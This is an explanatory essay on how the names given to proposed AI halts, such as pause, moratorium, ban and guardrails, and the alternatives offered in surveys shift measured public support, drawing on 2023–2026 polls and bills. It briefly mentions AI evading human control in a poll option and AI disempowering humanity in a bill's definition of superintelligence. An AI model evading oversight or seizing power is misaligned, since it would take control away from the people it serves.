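# How Names and Framing Affect Support for an AI Pause

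## What framing is and what the pause proposals have been called

An AI pause is a temporary halt to developing AI systems beyond some level of capability. Since 2023, campaigners, legislators and some of the companies that build these systems have proposed halts or similar measures, but they have rarely agreed on what to call them. "Moratorium" is the legal and diplomatic term for a pause. A ban goes further because it either has no end date or lifts only if someone meets a demanding condition. Survey researchers have known for decades that wording can change the share of people who back a policy, sometimes by twenty points or more. It is easier to find out whether wording has this effect for AI than whether the effect would last through a real political fight.

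The main names arrived in this order:

- March 2023: signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, ask AI labs for a six-month "pause".
- October 2025: signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a "prohibition" until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in.
- March 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduces the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a "moratorium" on building the sites where AI runs.
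- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announces a permanent "ban" joined to a temporary "pause".
- November 2026: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company behind ChatGPT, propose "limits" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

### The two open letters and their other names

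The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories of its 2023 letter asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". During the six months, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. If the labs did not act quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". So two of the names were used from the start, "pause" for what labs do voluntarily and "moratorium" for what a government imposes. The letter also includes the disclaimer "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Its page is dated 22 March 2023, but Mila, the Quebec institute founded by AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, dates his signature to 29 March in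 *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The 2025 Statement is one sentence long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it: scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though its legal and political definitions are disputed. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The preamble also lists reasons for concern, ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and extinction, but none of them appears in the sentence that people sign. This framing looks deliberate, since it lets people who worry about jobs and people who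 worry about extinction sign the same demand. The Statement was released on October 22, according to the organisers' newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*; a list of open letters on the institute's site dates it a month too early.

That newsletter's title uses "Ban" where the Statement uses "prohibition". The Center for AI Safety, another advocacy group, used a third word for the same sentence when its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* announced a "Bipartisan Coalition for Superintelligence Moratorium". Most people expect a moratorium, unlike a ban, to end. The Statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no end date, and those conditions are demanding enough that "ban" is the closer fit.

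The data center bill has also been described in several ways. Its title uses the word "moratorium." *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, calls it "a reasonable pause," and *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, calls it "a temporary prohibition."

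Journalists also rename proposals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported the request for Fortune in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, under a headline about an "AI slowdown plan". "Limits" is an even vaguer term. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be.

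A proposal's name is therefore a poor guide to its content. Measuring how a name affects support requires changing the name while keeping the content the same.

### Frames, counterframes, cues and salience

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others in a person's judgment. The political scientist James Druckman sorted research on framing into two kinds in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), and the distinction matters for AI.

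Equivalency framing describes the same thing in different words, such as calling a yogurt "97% fat-free" instead of "3% fat". The best-known experiment, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that saves 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programs, described by the number of deaths. Either 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In this group, 78% took the gamble and only 22% took the certain option, 50 points fewer than in the first group.

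A second example in Druckman is closer to a pause. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. The two mean the same thing, yet support was about half as high with the harsher verb. It is reasonable to guess that the word "ban" also reduces support for an AI proposal. The comparison is uncertain, though, because people in the 1970s had heard a great deal about Communists and most people today have heard little about superintelligence.

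Druckman counts a difference like this one as equivalency framing only if the two wordings are logically equivalent. Calling the Statement a "prohibition" for half of a sample and a "ban" for the other half would meet that condition, but asking one half about a six-month pause and the other about a permanent ban would not, because those are two different questions. A pollster who found more support for the six-month pause would probably have learned that people prefer the milder policy, which has little to do with names.

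Even strictly equivalent phrasings can convey different information. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support and one-third oppose. A speaker who mentions only the two-thirds reveals which side she is on, and listeners may be responding to that. Similarly, someone who hears a senator say "ban" instead of "pause" may take it as a sign of how worried the senator is.

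Emphasis framing stresses one consideration over another, as when a politician presents an AI halt as a matter of jobs instead of extinction. Two emphasis frames present different facts, so people can respond to them differently without being inconsistent. Druckman cites work in which people tended to support government spending on the poor when the question stressed the chance to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question stressed higher taxes. A frame can also change people's reasons without changing their position. In another study he describes, white respondents opposed affirmative action under both frames, but racial prejudice drove the opposition under one and a sense of threat to their own interests drove it under the other. Similarly, two reasons for an AI pause might get the same percentage of support in a poll, but from quite different groups of people.

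According to a review by Brugman and a colleague, about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames. Critics complain that these experiments are hard to distinguish from research on which topics people have on their minds. Defenders reply that politicians rarely argue by swapping synonyms. Both points seem right, but the defenders' point matters more for a pause campaign, because its opponents will not restate the proposal in equivalent terms.

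A counterframe is an opponent's competing presentation of the same proposal. For example, a council may present a bike lane as safety for schoolchildren, while shopkeepers on the street present it as the loss of twelve parking spaces. The standard counterframe to an AI pause is that it would let China win.

A party cue is information about which party or politician backs a proposal, which people use as a shortcut to an opinion. A voter who has never heard of either candidate for county treasurer looks for the D or the R beside the name. Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, build on earlier findings that citizens will take either side of a policy if their party endorses it. In their experiment, cues had less influence when people could readily classify the policy as liberal or conservative. A halt to superintelligence is hard to classify that way,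 so if the result carries over, party cues should influence opinion on it more than on a tax cut.

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. A man may want the town library open on Sundays, say so in every survey, and never once choose a councillor on that ground. High support with low salience is common and gives a legislator little to fear. (Framing researchers also use the word for how readily a consideration comes to mind, which causes some confusion.)

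### How researchers measure a framing effect

The basic tool for studying framing is the split-ballot experiment, in which a pollster randomly gives half of the respondents one wording and half another. The two halves should be similar in age, party and other respects, so the wording is the most likely explanation for any difference in their answers too large to be chance. If several features of the wording change at once, the experiment cannot show which one caused the difference. It also measures people's opinions only a few seconds after they read the wording, usually without presenting an opposing argument.

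How large is too large to be luck? The usual yardstick is the standard error of the difference between two groups:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that support the proposal, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds that 58% of one half support a "pause" and 52% of the other half support a "ban" on the same terms. The first term is 0.58 × 0.42 / 500, or 0.000487, and the second is 0.52 × 0.48 / 500, or 0.000499. The square root of their sum, 0.000986, is 0.031, so the standard error is about 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either way, which here is 6.2 points. The true gap could therefore be anything from just below zero to about twelve points, so this poll is not enough to conclude that "pause" has more support than "ban". With 1,000 people in each half,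 the interval would shrink to about 4.4 points either way, and a six-point gap would be large enough to exclude zero.

Pollsters usually print a margin of error for the whole sample, around three points for 1,000 people, but the margin for a comparison between the two halves is double that. It is larger still for subgroups. If each half includes only 150 Republicans, the gap between their answers to the two wordings has a margin of about eleven points, so most claims that a phrase "works with Republicans" need a much bigger survey than the one they are based on. The margin also covers only random sampling error, not the effects of a skewed sample or a loaded question.

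A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated policies instead of supporting or opposing one. People tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, and a forced choice prevents them from simply agreeing. It shows which option people prefer but not whether they like either one, and the result depends heavily on how attractive the pollster made the alternative. A six-month pause will do well against "no rules at all" and perhaps badly against "strict safety testing".

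When campaign consultants have thirty slogans to compare, they often use maximum difference scaling. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the best and the worst. In a set of four, those two picks show which message the respondent prefers in every pair except the middle two, so the researcher can rank a long list without asking anyone to rank it. But the scores are relative, so the top message may still be weak. People are also not especially good at judging what would persuade them, let alone other people.

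In a dial test, a group of people, often only a few dozen, watches a speech or an advertisement and turns dials up or down from second to second to show how they feel about it. This is useful for finding the sentence where an audience starts to lose interest or approval. But the test measures how people feel about the words as they hear them, which may have little to do with what they think of the policy later, and the group is usually too small to represent the public.

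Conjoint experiments come closest to isolating how each feature of a proposal affects support. Researchers list the features (how long the halt lasts, what it covers, who enforces it, whether China joins), combine them at random into pairs of proposals, and ask respondents to choose one from each pair. They then average the choices over all the combinations to estimate each feature's effect. If proposals that include China are chosen 60% of the time and proposals that leave it out are chosen 40% of the time, including China raises a proposal's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points. This does not mean that 60% of the public would vote for a treaty that includes China. A positive average effect also does not mean that most people like a feature, because a minority with a strong preference for it can outweigh a majority with a mild preference against it.

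The details of the question strongly affect the results of all these methods. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. Much of the polling on AI also comes from groups with a stake in the result, so a percentage is of little use without the sponsor's name and the exact wording. The newsletter in which the Future of Life Institute celebrated its signatures also reported that nearly 70% of US voters consider oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. A hurried reader could easily take that figure as support for the prohibition mentioned a few lines earlier, although the voters had answered about oversight.

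### Four tests of a durable coalition

Most claims about public support for a pause go no further than a single poll with 65% in favor. A durable coalition needs support from groups that usually disagree, and that support has to last over time and hold up when people are offered a rival policy, hear a counterargument or learn their party's position. Each of these four tests is a separate question that needs its own kind of evidence.

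1. Does support survive a rival policy? Legislators choose among bills, and somebody will always offer a milder one. The evidence comes from forced choices and conjoint experiments in which the rival is one that real opponents would propose, such as safety standards without a halt.

2. Does it survive a counterargument? Here respondents need to read the case against the proposal, in words its opponents would accept as their own, before they answer. In a working paper for Northwestern University Chong and Druckman found that counterframes always work on people whose first opinion was weak, however much time has passed since the first frame, and that repeating the counterframe can strengthen it. If most opinions about an AI pause are weak, which seems likely while few people have thought about it for long, a lead measured without a counterargument is a lead in a race with one runner.

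3. Does it survive a party cue? A split ballot can name a Republican backer to one group, a Democratic backer to a second and nobody to a third. If each party's voters then move toward their own side, the bipartisan majority existed only because nobody had yet told them which side they were on. There is some hope for campaigners in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary of experiments by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that clear information about a policy weakens the pull of party. Urging people to think harder had no measurable effect.

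4. Does it survive time? The strongest evidence comes from going back to the same people weeks or months later. Repeating a question with fresh samples is cheaper, but it shows only the net change, and a steady 60% can hide a great many people switching in both directions. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on AI opinion. The database they draw on, some 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, stops in 2023, two years before anyone could have asked about the Statement.

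## Asking to pause, slow down, ban or set standards

Long before anyone polled about AI, pollsters learned that a harsher verb can reduce support for a policy. In 1941 the American researcher Donald Rugg reported an experiment on public speeches against democracy. Interviewers asked one sample whether the United States should allow such speeches and a matching sample whether it should forbid them. Among people with an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, a gap of 21 points between equivalent answers. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the gap again in the 1970s.

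The psychologists Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz argued in 1986 that the gap comes mostly from people without a strong view. When asked whether to forbid something, such a person thinks about the act of forbidding, finds no great reason for it and answers no. When asked whether to allow it, she finds no great reason for that either and again answers no. The first "no" counts as tolerance and the second as intolerance, though her opinion is the same. Later experiments on other topics have found gaps of very different sizes, which makes sense if more people lack a strong view on some topics than on others.

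Many people are probably indifferent to AI. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Its researchers cautioned that polls on the subject might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". If Hippler and Schwarz are right, more people should say no to "Should the government allow companies to build superintelligence?" than say yes to "Should the government ban superintelligence?" The AI polls below don't test this prediction, because none of them changes only the verb. They change how long the halt lasts, what ends it, which arguments come first or what the alternative is, and some of these changes matter much more than the verb probably does.

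### Three wordings of one pause

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 US adults about the 2023 open letter on April 3, a few days after its release. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The pause was supported by 69% and opposed by 13%, while 18% were not sure.

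That introduction gave only one side. To find out whether it had tilted the answers, YouGov ran a follow-up between April 7 and 11 with 1,000 adult citizens, and randomly gave each of them one of three wordings:

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with no introduction | 57% | 22% |
| The original, with the letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The original plus critics, who said the letter overstated risks and threatened useful research | 60% | 20% |

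(When Rethink Priorities quotes this poll, the lowest figure is 58%.) YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. It did not print the size of the three groups, but an even split would put about 333 people in each. With the formula for the standard error given earlier, the comparison between 57% and 61% works out like this:

SE = √( 0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333 ) = 0.038

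The 95% interval is therefore about 7.5 points either way, so the true effect of adding the letter could be anywhere from minus 3.5 to plus 11.5 points. The second and third wordings differ by only one point. The differences among the three results could therefore be due to chance, but wording may still matter. The poll can rule out an effect as large as Rugg's, but it could easily have missed one of five or six points. YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people per group, about seven times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points.

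All three versions used the word "pause". The experiment tested arguments placed before the question, so it doesn't show whether "moratorium" or "ban" would have received less support.

An unplanned comparison showed a larger difference. The original wording drew 69% support on April 3 and 61% in the follow-up about a week later. The interval around that difference is 5.3 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The letter may have faded from the news, and the preceding questions had also changed. On April 3 respondents had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while in the follow-up they had first rated nine ways humanity might end, from nuclear weapons to alien invasion. Support was lower after that list, although one might expect it to make people keener on a pause. Whatever the cause, support under the same wording fell by eight points, twice the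 largest difference between any two wordings.

### Why the pause polls do not make a trend

Rethink Priorities asked about the same open letter later that April, and estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. To make the question more even-handed, its researchers wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed instead of giving the figure of more than 1,000, briefly stated what other technology leaders thought, and let people choose a neutral answer.

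The neutral answer explains only a few points of the drop, since about 20% of people took no side in YouGov's two-sided version, compared with 24% in Rethink Priorities' version. Among people who did take a side, 75% backed the pause in YouGov's version and 67% in Rethink Priorities'. The rest of the difference must come from something else, such as the smaller number of signatories, the wording of the counterargument or the sample, which Rethink Priorities recruited on the survey platform Prolific and then adjusted statistically to resemble the country.

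Support was back up a few weeks later, when the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to artificial minds, repeated YouGov's original question. Its survey, fielded from May to July 2023, found 69.1% in support (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). A companion version, written from the critics' point of view, drew 65.9%.

By 2025 pollsters were asking about a different kind of pause, one that would last until a condition was met. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that respondents favored, by 67% to 16%, a pause on AI that can do most tasks better than people, which would last "until stronger regulations are in place". The polling company funded the survey itself and interviewed 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI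 Development* (2025), published on the Future of Life Institute's website, just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven. This result is easily confused with the 64% who, on a separate question about superhuman AI, said either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should first confirm that it can be controlled and made safe.

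| Poll | Fielded | The halt on offer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 3, 2023 | Six months, some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| YouGov, follow-up | April 7–11, 2023 | The same, in three wordings | 57–61% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | A pause on some AI research, with a counterargument and a neutral option | 51% |
| Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | Six months, YouGov's original wording | 69% |
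| Verasight | July–August 2025 | Until stronger regulations exist | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | Immediate, until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |

In April 2023, estimates of support for a pause ranged over 18 points, from Rethink Priorities' 51% to YouGov's 69%. Verasight's 67%, just over two years later, looks like a 16-point gain when compared with the first figure and a stall when compared with the second. Since estimates varied by more than that within one month, a 16-point difference between two pollsters is no evidence that anybody changed their mind.

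The policies also differ. The six-month halt on "some kinds" of AI has a fixed length but doesn't specify which kinds it covers. Verasight's pause has a clearer target but no fixed end, since it lasts until the rules are ready. A respondent who thought six months was too short to fix anything might well favor Verasight's pause, while one who would tolerate any six-month halt might not favor an open-ended one.

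Support can differ between surveys even when the same research team asks an identical question. In 2023 the Sentience Institute asked two separate samples about a ban on developing sentience in AI. Support was 61.5% in the first sample, surveyed in April and May, and 69.5% in the second, which began in May. The first sample had more than 1,100 people and the second had 1,099, so the gap is about four standard errors. Anthis and colleagues suggest that it may be due to the later date, random variation or the surrounding questions, which dealt more with risks to humans in the second questionnaire. The surrounding questions seem the most likely explanation, because support for two other bans, on robot-human hybrids and on AI-enhanced humans, was also about five points higher in the second questionnaire.

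A usable trend requires the same pollster to ask the same question of the same population, ideally at the same point in the questionnaire. YouGov has come close to this on a related subject, but the pause polls include nothing comparable. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and YouGov (2026) found 45% three years later.

### Slowing and banning, one at a time

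The Sentience Institute's survey of May to July 2023 is more useful for comparing demands than the questions so far, which were all about a pause, because it asked the same 1,099 people about slowing AI and about banning some of it. Anthis and colleagues report that 71.3% agreed with "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development", and 71.0% agreed when the statement named government regulation instead of campaigns. Fewer agreed with bans, with 62.9% in favor of banning artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than humans and 64.4% in favor of a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems.

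Support for a ban was about eight points lower than support for a slowdown, even though the ban covered only systems beyond human ability and the slowdown applied to AI in general. That gap is small given how much stricter a ban is. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) combined three slowdown statements into one score and three ban statements into another, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Mean support was even closer on these scores, at 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for banning.

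The two scores also rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.64. That figure understates the link, because each score measures opinion imperfectly. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, which Bullock and colleagues put at 0.77 and 0.79:

0.64 / √(0.77 × 0.79) = 0.82

The number would be much lower if people sharply distinguished "slow it down" from "ban the dangerous kind". Most respondents seem to have had a general feeling about restraining AI and applied it to whichever statement they were shown. They did distinguish the two to some extent, though. After Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk, people who trusted AI companies were still less supportive of a slowdown, but no less supportive of a ban.

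In the same survey, 48.9% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, 30.0% said the pace was fine, 18.6% were not sure and 2.5% said it was too slow. Yet 71.0% supported regulation to slow AI down, so at least 22% of the sample supported slowing AI without saying it was moving too fast. Some of them may have had good reasons, such as wanting a margin of safety. Others perhaps tended to agree with whatever the survey proposed.

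A reverse-worded statement in the questionnaire gives a rough measure of the habit of agreeing. Respondents also rated "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". The supportive version averaged 4.90, which is 0.90 above the midpoint of 4, so without that habit the opposing version should have averaged 3.10. Bullock and colleagues report 3.40. If the habit raised both answers equally, it added 0.15 to each. When agreement is near 70%, an increase of that size adds about three percentage points to the share who agree. The 0.15 is an average, so a few people who agree with everything could produce it by themselves.

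Some respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey probably supported both an immediate pause and unrestricted AI development. The survey let them rate several approaches without having to choose among them. Among adults who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do, an immediate pause ranked second of all the approaches, yet 39% supported unrestricted development.

When people rate policies separately, milder ones usually get more support. Nearly three-quarters of Bryson Gillette's respondents backed slow, heavily regulated development, while just under two-thirds backed a pause. Rethink Priorities found 70% support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 19 points more than for its pause, though the agency question had no neutral option. In YouGov's poll of spring 2026, 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and another 27%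 "somewhat more regulated", while 4% wanted less regulation. These results don't show how much support a pause would get if people had to choose between it and a milder policy. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published in September 2026, is that Americans want to "slow development but not stop it". That is hard to reconcile with the views of the Sentience Institute's respondents, most of whom would slow AI and would also ban its most advanced forms, unless people distinguish between slowing and stopping only when they compare the two.

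### What the ban is up against

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely US voters on opt-in web panels to compare options. The institute wrote and ran the questionnaire itself, and the title of its results, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), suggests that it welcomed the findings, but it also published the full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026).

The survey included three policies for advanced AI, which voters saw two at a time:

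- No regulation. AI systems face no requirements, and the people who use them bear all responsibility for illegal acts.
- Regulatory guardrails. Companies must adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including measures that prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons and "from evading human control".
- Ban. Building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" becomes illegal "for the time being", until further research proves that such systems would be safe.

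Voters answered a parallel set of questions about new data centers in their own communities. In these questions, the version with guardrails also included promises of transparency rules and job protections such as retraining.

| Voters' preference | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
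| Data centers with guardrails, 73% | Data centers without AI rules, 6% | 20% |
| No new data centers, 57% | Data centers without AI rules, 21% | 22% |
| Data centers with guardrails, 47% | No new data centers, 38% | 15% |

Voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 45. The ban's name and terms were the same in both pairings, apart from a trivial difference in one phrase, so neither can explain the swing. At least 42% of the voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute reads the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation as refusing to leave AI unregulated more than wanting prohibition, and that seems right. The 63% still reflects a real preference. If Congress ever blocked every mandatory standard, the choice would be between a ban and no regulation, and most voters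 in this survey chose the ban.

Both pairings favor one side. "No regulation" is easy to beat, since hardly anyone wants it and the description includes no argument in its favor. The guardrails option is much harder to beat, because voters read that models would have to include protections against escaping human control, and the description assumes that these protections work. The signatories of the 2025 Statement want to prohibit superintelligence because they doubt that anybody knows how to build such protections. A voter who takes the description at face value expects guardrails to provide both the safety that the ban promises and the new technology, so she has little reason to choose the ban. A fairer test would add that some experts think no such guardrail exists yet, and that other experts think a ban would be impossible to enforce.

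The institute says that most of its policy questions are forced choices that pair each option with its strongest objection. Some questions elsewhere in the survey do give arguments from supporters and opponents, but the two pairings that include the AI ban give none. They don't mention slower innovation, China or the difficulty of proving anything safe, so the 21% and the 63% both measure opinion before any argument.

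The label "Ban" is also misleading. The policy that voters saw under that heading is a conditional pause, because it is temporary and ends when research shows that stronger systems are safe. The institute's charts call it "an outright ban". The same text might have drawn more than 21% with the heading "Pause", but the survey has no version with that heading.

For data centers, the institute avoided the word "ban" and worded the option as "Do not allow data centers". It drew 38% against guardrails, 17 points more than the AI ban drew against its own guardrails. This gap doesn't show that the softer verb raised support, as Rugg's work might suggest, because a data center next door is a different thing from a more powerful model somewhere else, and the two sets of guardrails also differ. Comparing the two data center pairings is more reliable because the wording of the refusal is the same in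 both. Refusing new data centers had 57% support when the alternative was data centers without AI rules and 38%, 19 points less, when the alternative came with guardrails.

One conclusion in the institute's report overstates support for local data centers. The report says large majorities in both parties accept one with guardrails, but those majorities come from a pairing that offered voters only a data center with rules or one without. When voters could also refuse, 47% accepted.

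The AI Policy Institute reports using split-sample experiments for several topics, but its published results mark no split sample or random order, and they show fewer respondents only for the questions on past vote and party leaning. Most likely all 1,007 voters answered every pairing, perhaps in the printed order. If so, the same people gave the 63% and the 21%, so the gap cannot come from a difference between two groups, but each answer may have affected the next. Voters who had just chosen guardrails over no regulation may have wanted to stay consistent when guardrails came up again two questions later. That could explain some of the ban's defeat, though hardly a drop of 42 points.

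The institute also points out that government oversight had majority support in eight questions, ranging from 59% to 78%. Those questions describe different policies, from security testing to mandatory standards, so the range mixes the effect of wording with the effect of content. Two of them are similar enough to compare. Formal review of advanced models before release had 65% support when voters read arguments from both sides and answered support or oppose, and 68% when they chose between it and light-touch oversight. The format therefore seems to matter little for a policy in the middle of the range. However, none of these questions included a stricter option, which oversight would have to compete with if a ban were also being considered.

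### From 82% to 21%

Of the same 1,007 voters, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that "AI companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" that they can control them. As worded, this is close to the policy that drew 21% a few questions later, since both stop companies from building something until somebody has shown that it is safe.

Support was 82% for the statement but 21% for a ban when the alternative was guardrails, a gap of 61 points. When the alternative was no regulation, the ban had 63%. The change of alternative therefore accounts for 42 points, or about two-thirds of the gap. The other 19 points come from all the other differences together (the label, the format, the kind of AI and the burden of proof). The split is not exact, since a different sequence of questions might divide the points differently. But it leaves less of the gap for the word "ban"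 to explain than comparing 82% with 21% would suggest.

The agree/disagree format must explain some of those 19 points. In the printed order, the statement came between one that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI, which Congress should address, and one proposing an off switch. Agreement was 84%, 82% and 86%, and none of the three statements leaned the other way, so nothing prompted voters who tend to agree to reconsider. That tendency added only about three points in the Sentience Institute's data, however. The Bryson Gillette survey may offer a better comparison. Its question about superhuman AI had a range of answers, from never developing it to developing it as fast as possible, and 64% chose never or only once it is safe. That is 18 points below the 82% who agreed with the statement. The two surveys differ in date, sample and definitions, but one would expect a lower figure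 when people can see the other answers.

The ban would also restrict companies sooner than the statement would. It covers any system more powerful than today's, so it would stop the next model from every leading company. The statement covers only AI smarter than humans, and in YouGov's poll of spring 2026 just 10% of Americans thought AI was already more intelligent than people. For most of the others, agreeing with the statement restricts nothing that exists and perhaps nothing they expect soon. The statement is also only about what companies "should not" do, while the ban makes the same conduct illegal. Many people think their neighbors should not play loud music at midnight but would be uneasy about making it a crime. The label "Ban" may also have lowered support by a few points, but no question in the survey isolates its effect.

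A voter could consistently agree with the statement and still choose guardrails over the ban. A rule that companies must show they can control a system before they build it is a safety standard, but it becomes a halt if no company can show this. On this reading, the 82% and the 66% may largely be the same people asking for the same thing. They might be surprised to learn that the rule they support would stop development, and they might then back away from it. The survey doesn't show whether they would still support the rule, because voters never read what would happen if a company failed the test.

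A better experiment would keep the policy fixed and vary only its name and the alternative offered. Every respondent would read the same rule, that no company may build AI smarter than people until the company has shown that it can control that AI. A random third would see the rule called a "ban", a third a "pause" and a third a "safety standard". Within each third, half would choose between the rule and no regulation, and half between the rule and a milder set of tests. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between two names when the alternative is the same, a pollster would need about 1,600 people in each of the six groups, or some 9,400 in all. That is less than half the number YouGov polled on April 3, 2023.

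## Naming the target as AI, superintelligence or data centers

Bans on AI, superintelligence and data centers would stop very different things. US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That covers chatbots, spam filters, route planners and the software banks use to spot stolen cards. A proposal to halt "AI" seems to threaten things people use every day, and campaigners have usually tried to avoid that impression. The signatories of the 2023 letter added that they didn't mean AI development in general, and YouGov asked about "some kinds" of AI development.

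"Superintelligence" sounds much narrower than "AI", since most people think it doesn't exist yet. "Data centers" is more concrete, because people can see them. In 2023, the Sentience Institute found almost equal support for banning smarter-than-human AI and for banning the data centers that could train it. But the second statement included the data centers' purpose, so both statements were about smarter-than-human AI. They didn't measure opposition to data centers for other reasons, such as water use.

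### The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could easily be modified to have such capabilities. A system also qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes undermining the US government. People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face "the corporate death penalty".

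The first test is looser than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system only has to match human performance. The summary doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range, or whether the system is compared with an average person or the best expert. The sponsors have also described their target in stricter terms. Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes a post in which Sanders called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human".

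| Description | How capable | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble of the 2025 Statement | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders's post, in Axios | Smarter than any human, and able to operate beyond our control | Not specified |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's office | Surpasses human intelligence | Not specified |
| Summary by Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds human performance | A broad range of tasks |

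These differences matter because existing systems may meet the loosest description but not the strictest. Axios reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as people at most tasks. If Brockman was right, Astra might already meet the act's first test while falling well short of the Statement's. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used a similar threshold in the bill summarized in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), but fewer systems would meet all of his conditions because he also required that the system work on its own for long periods and be able to modify itself.

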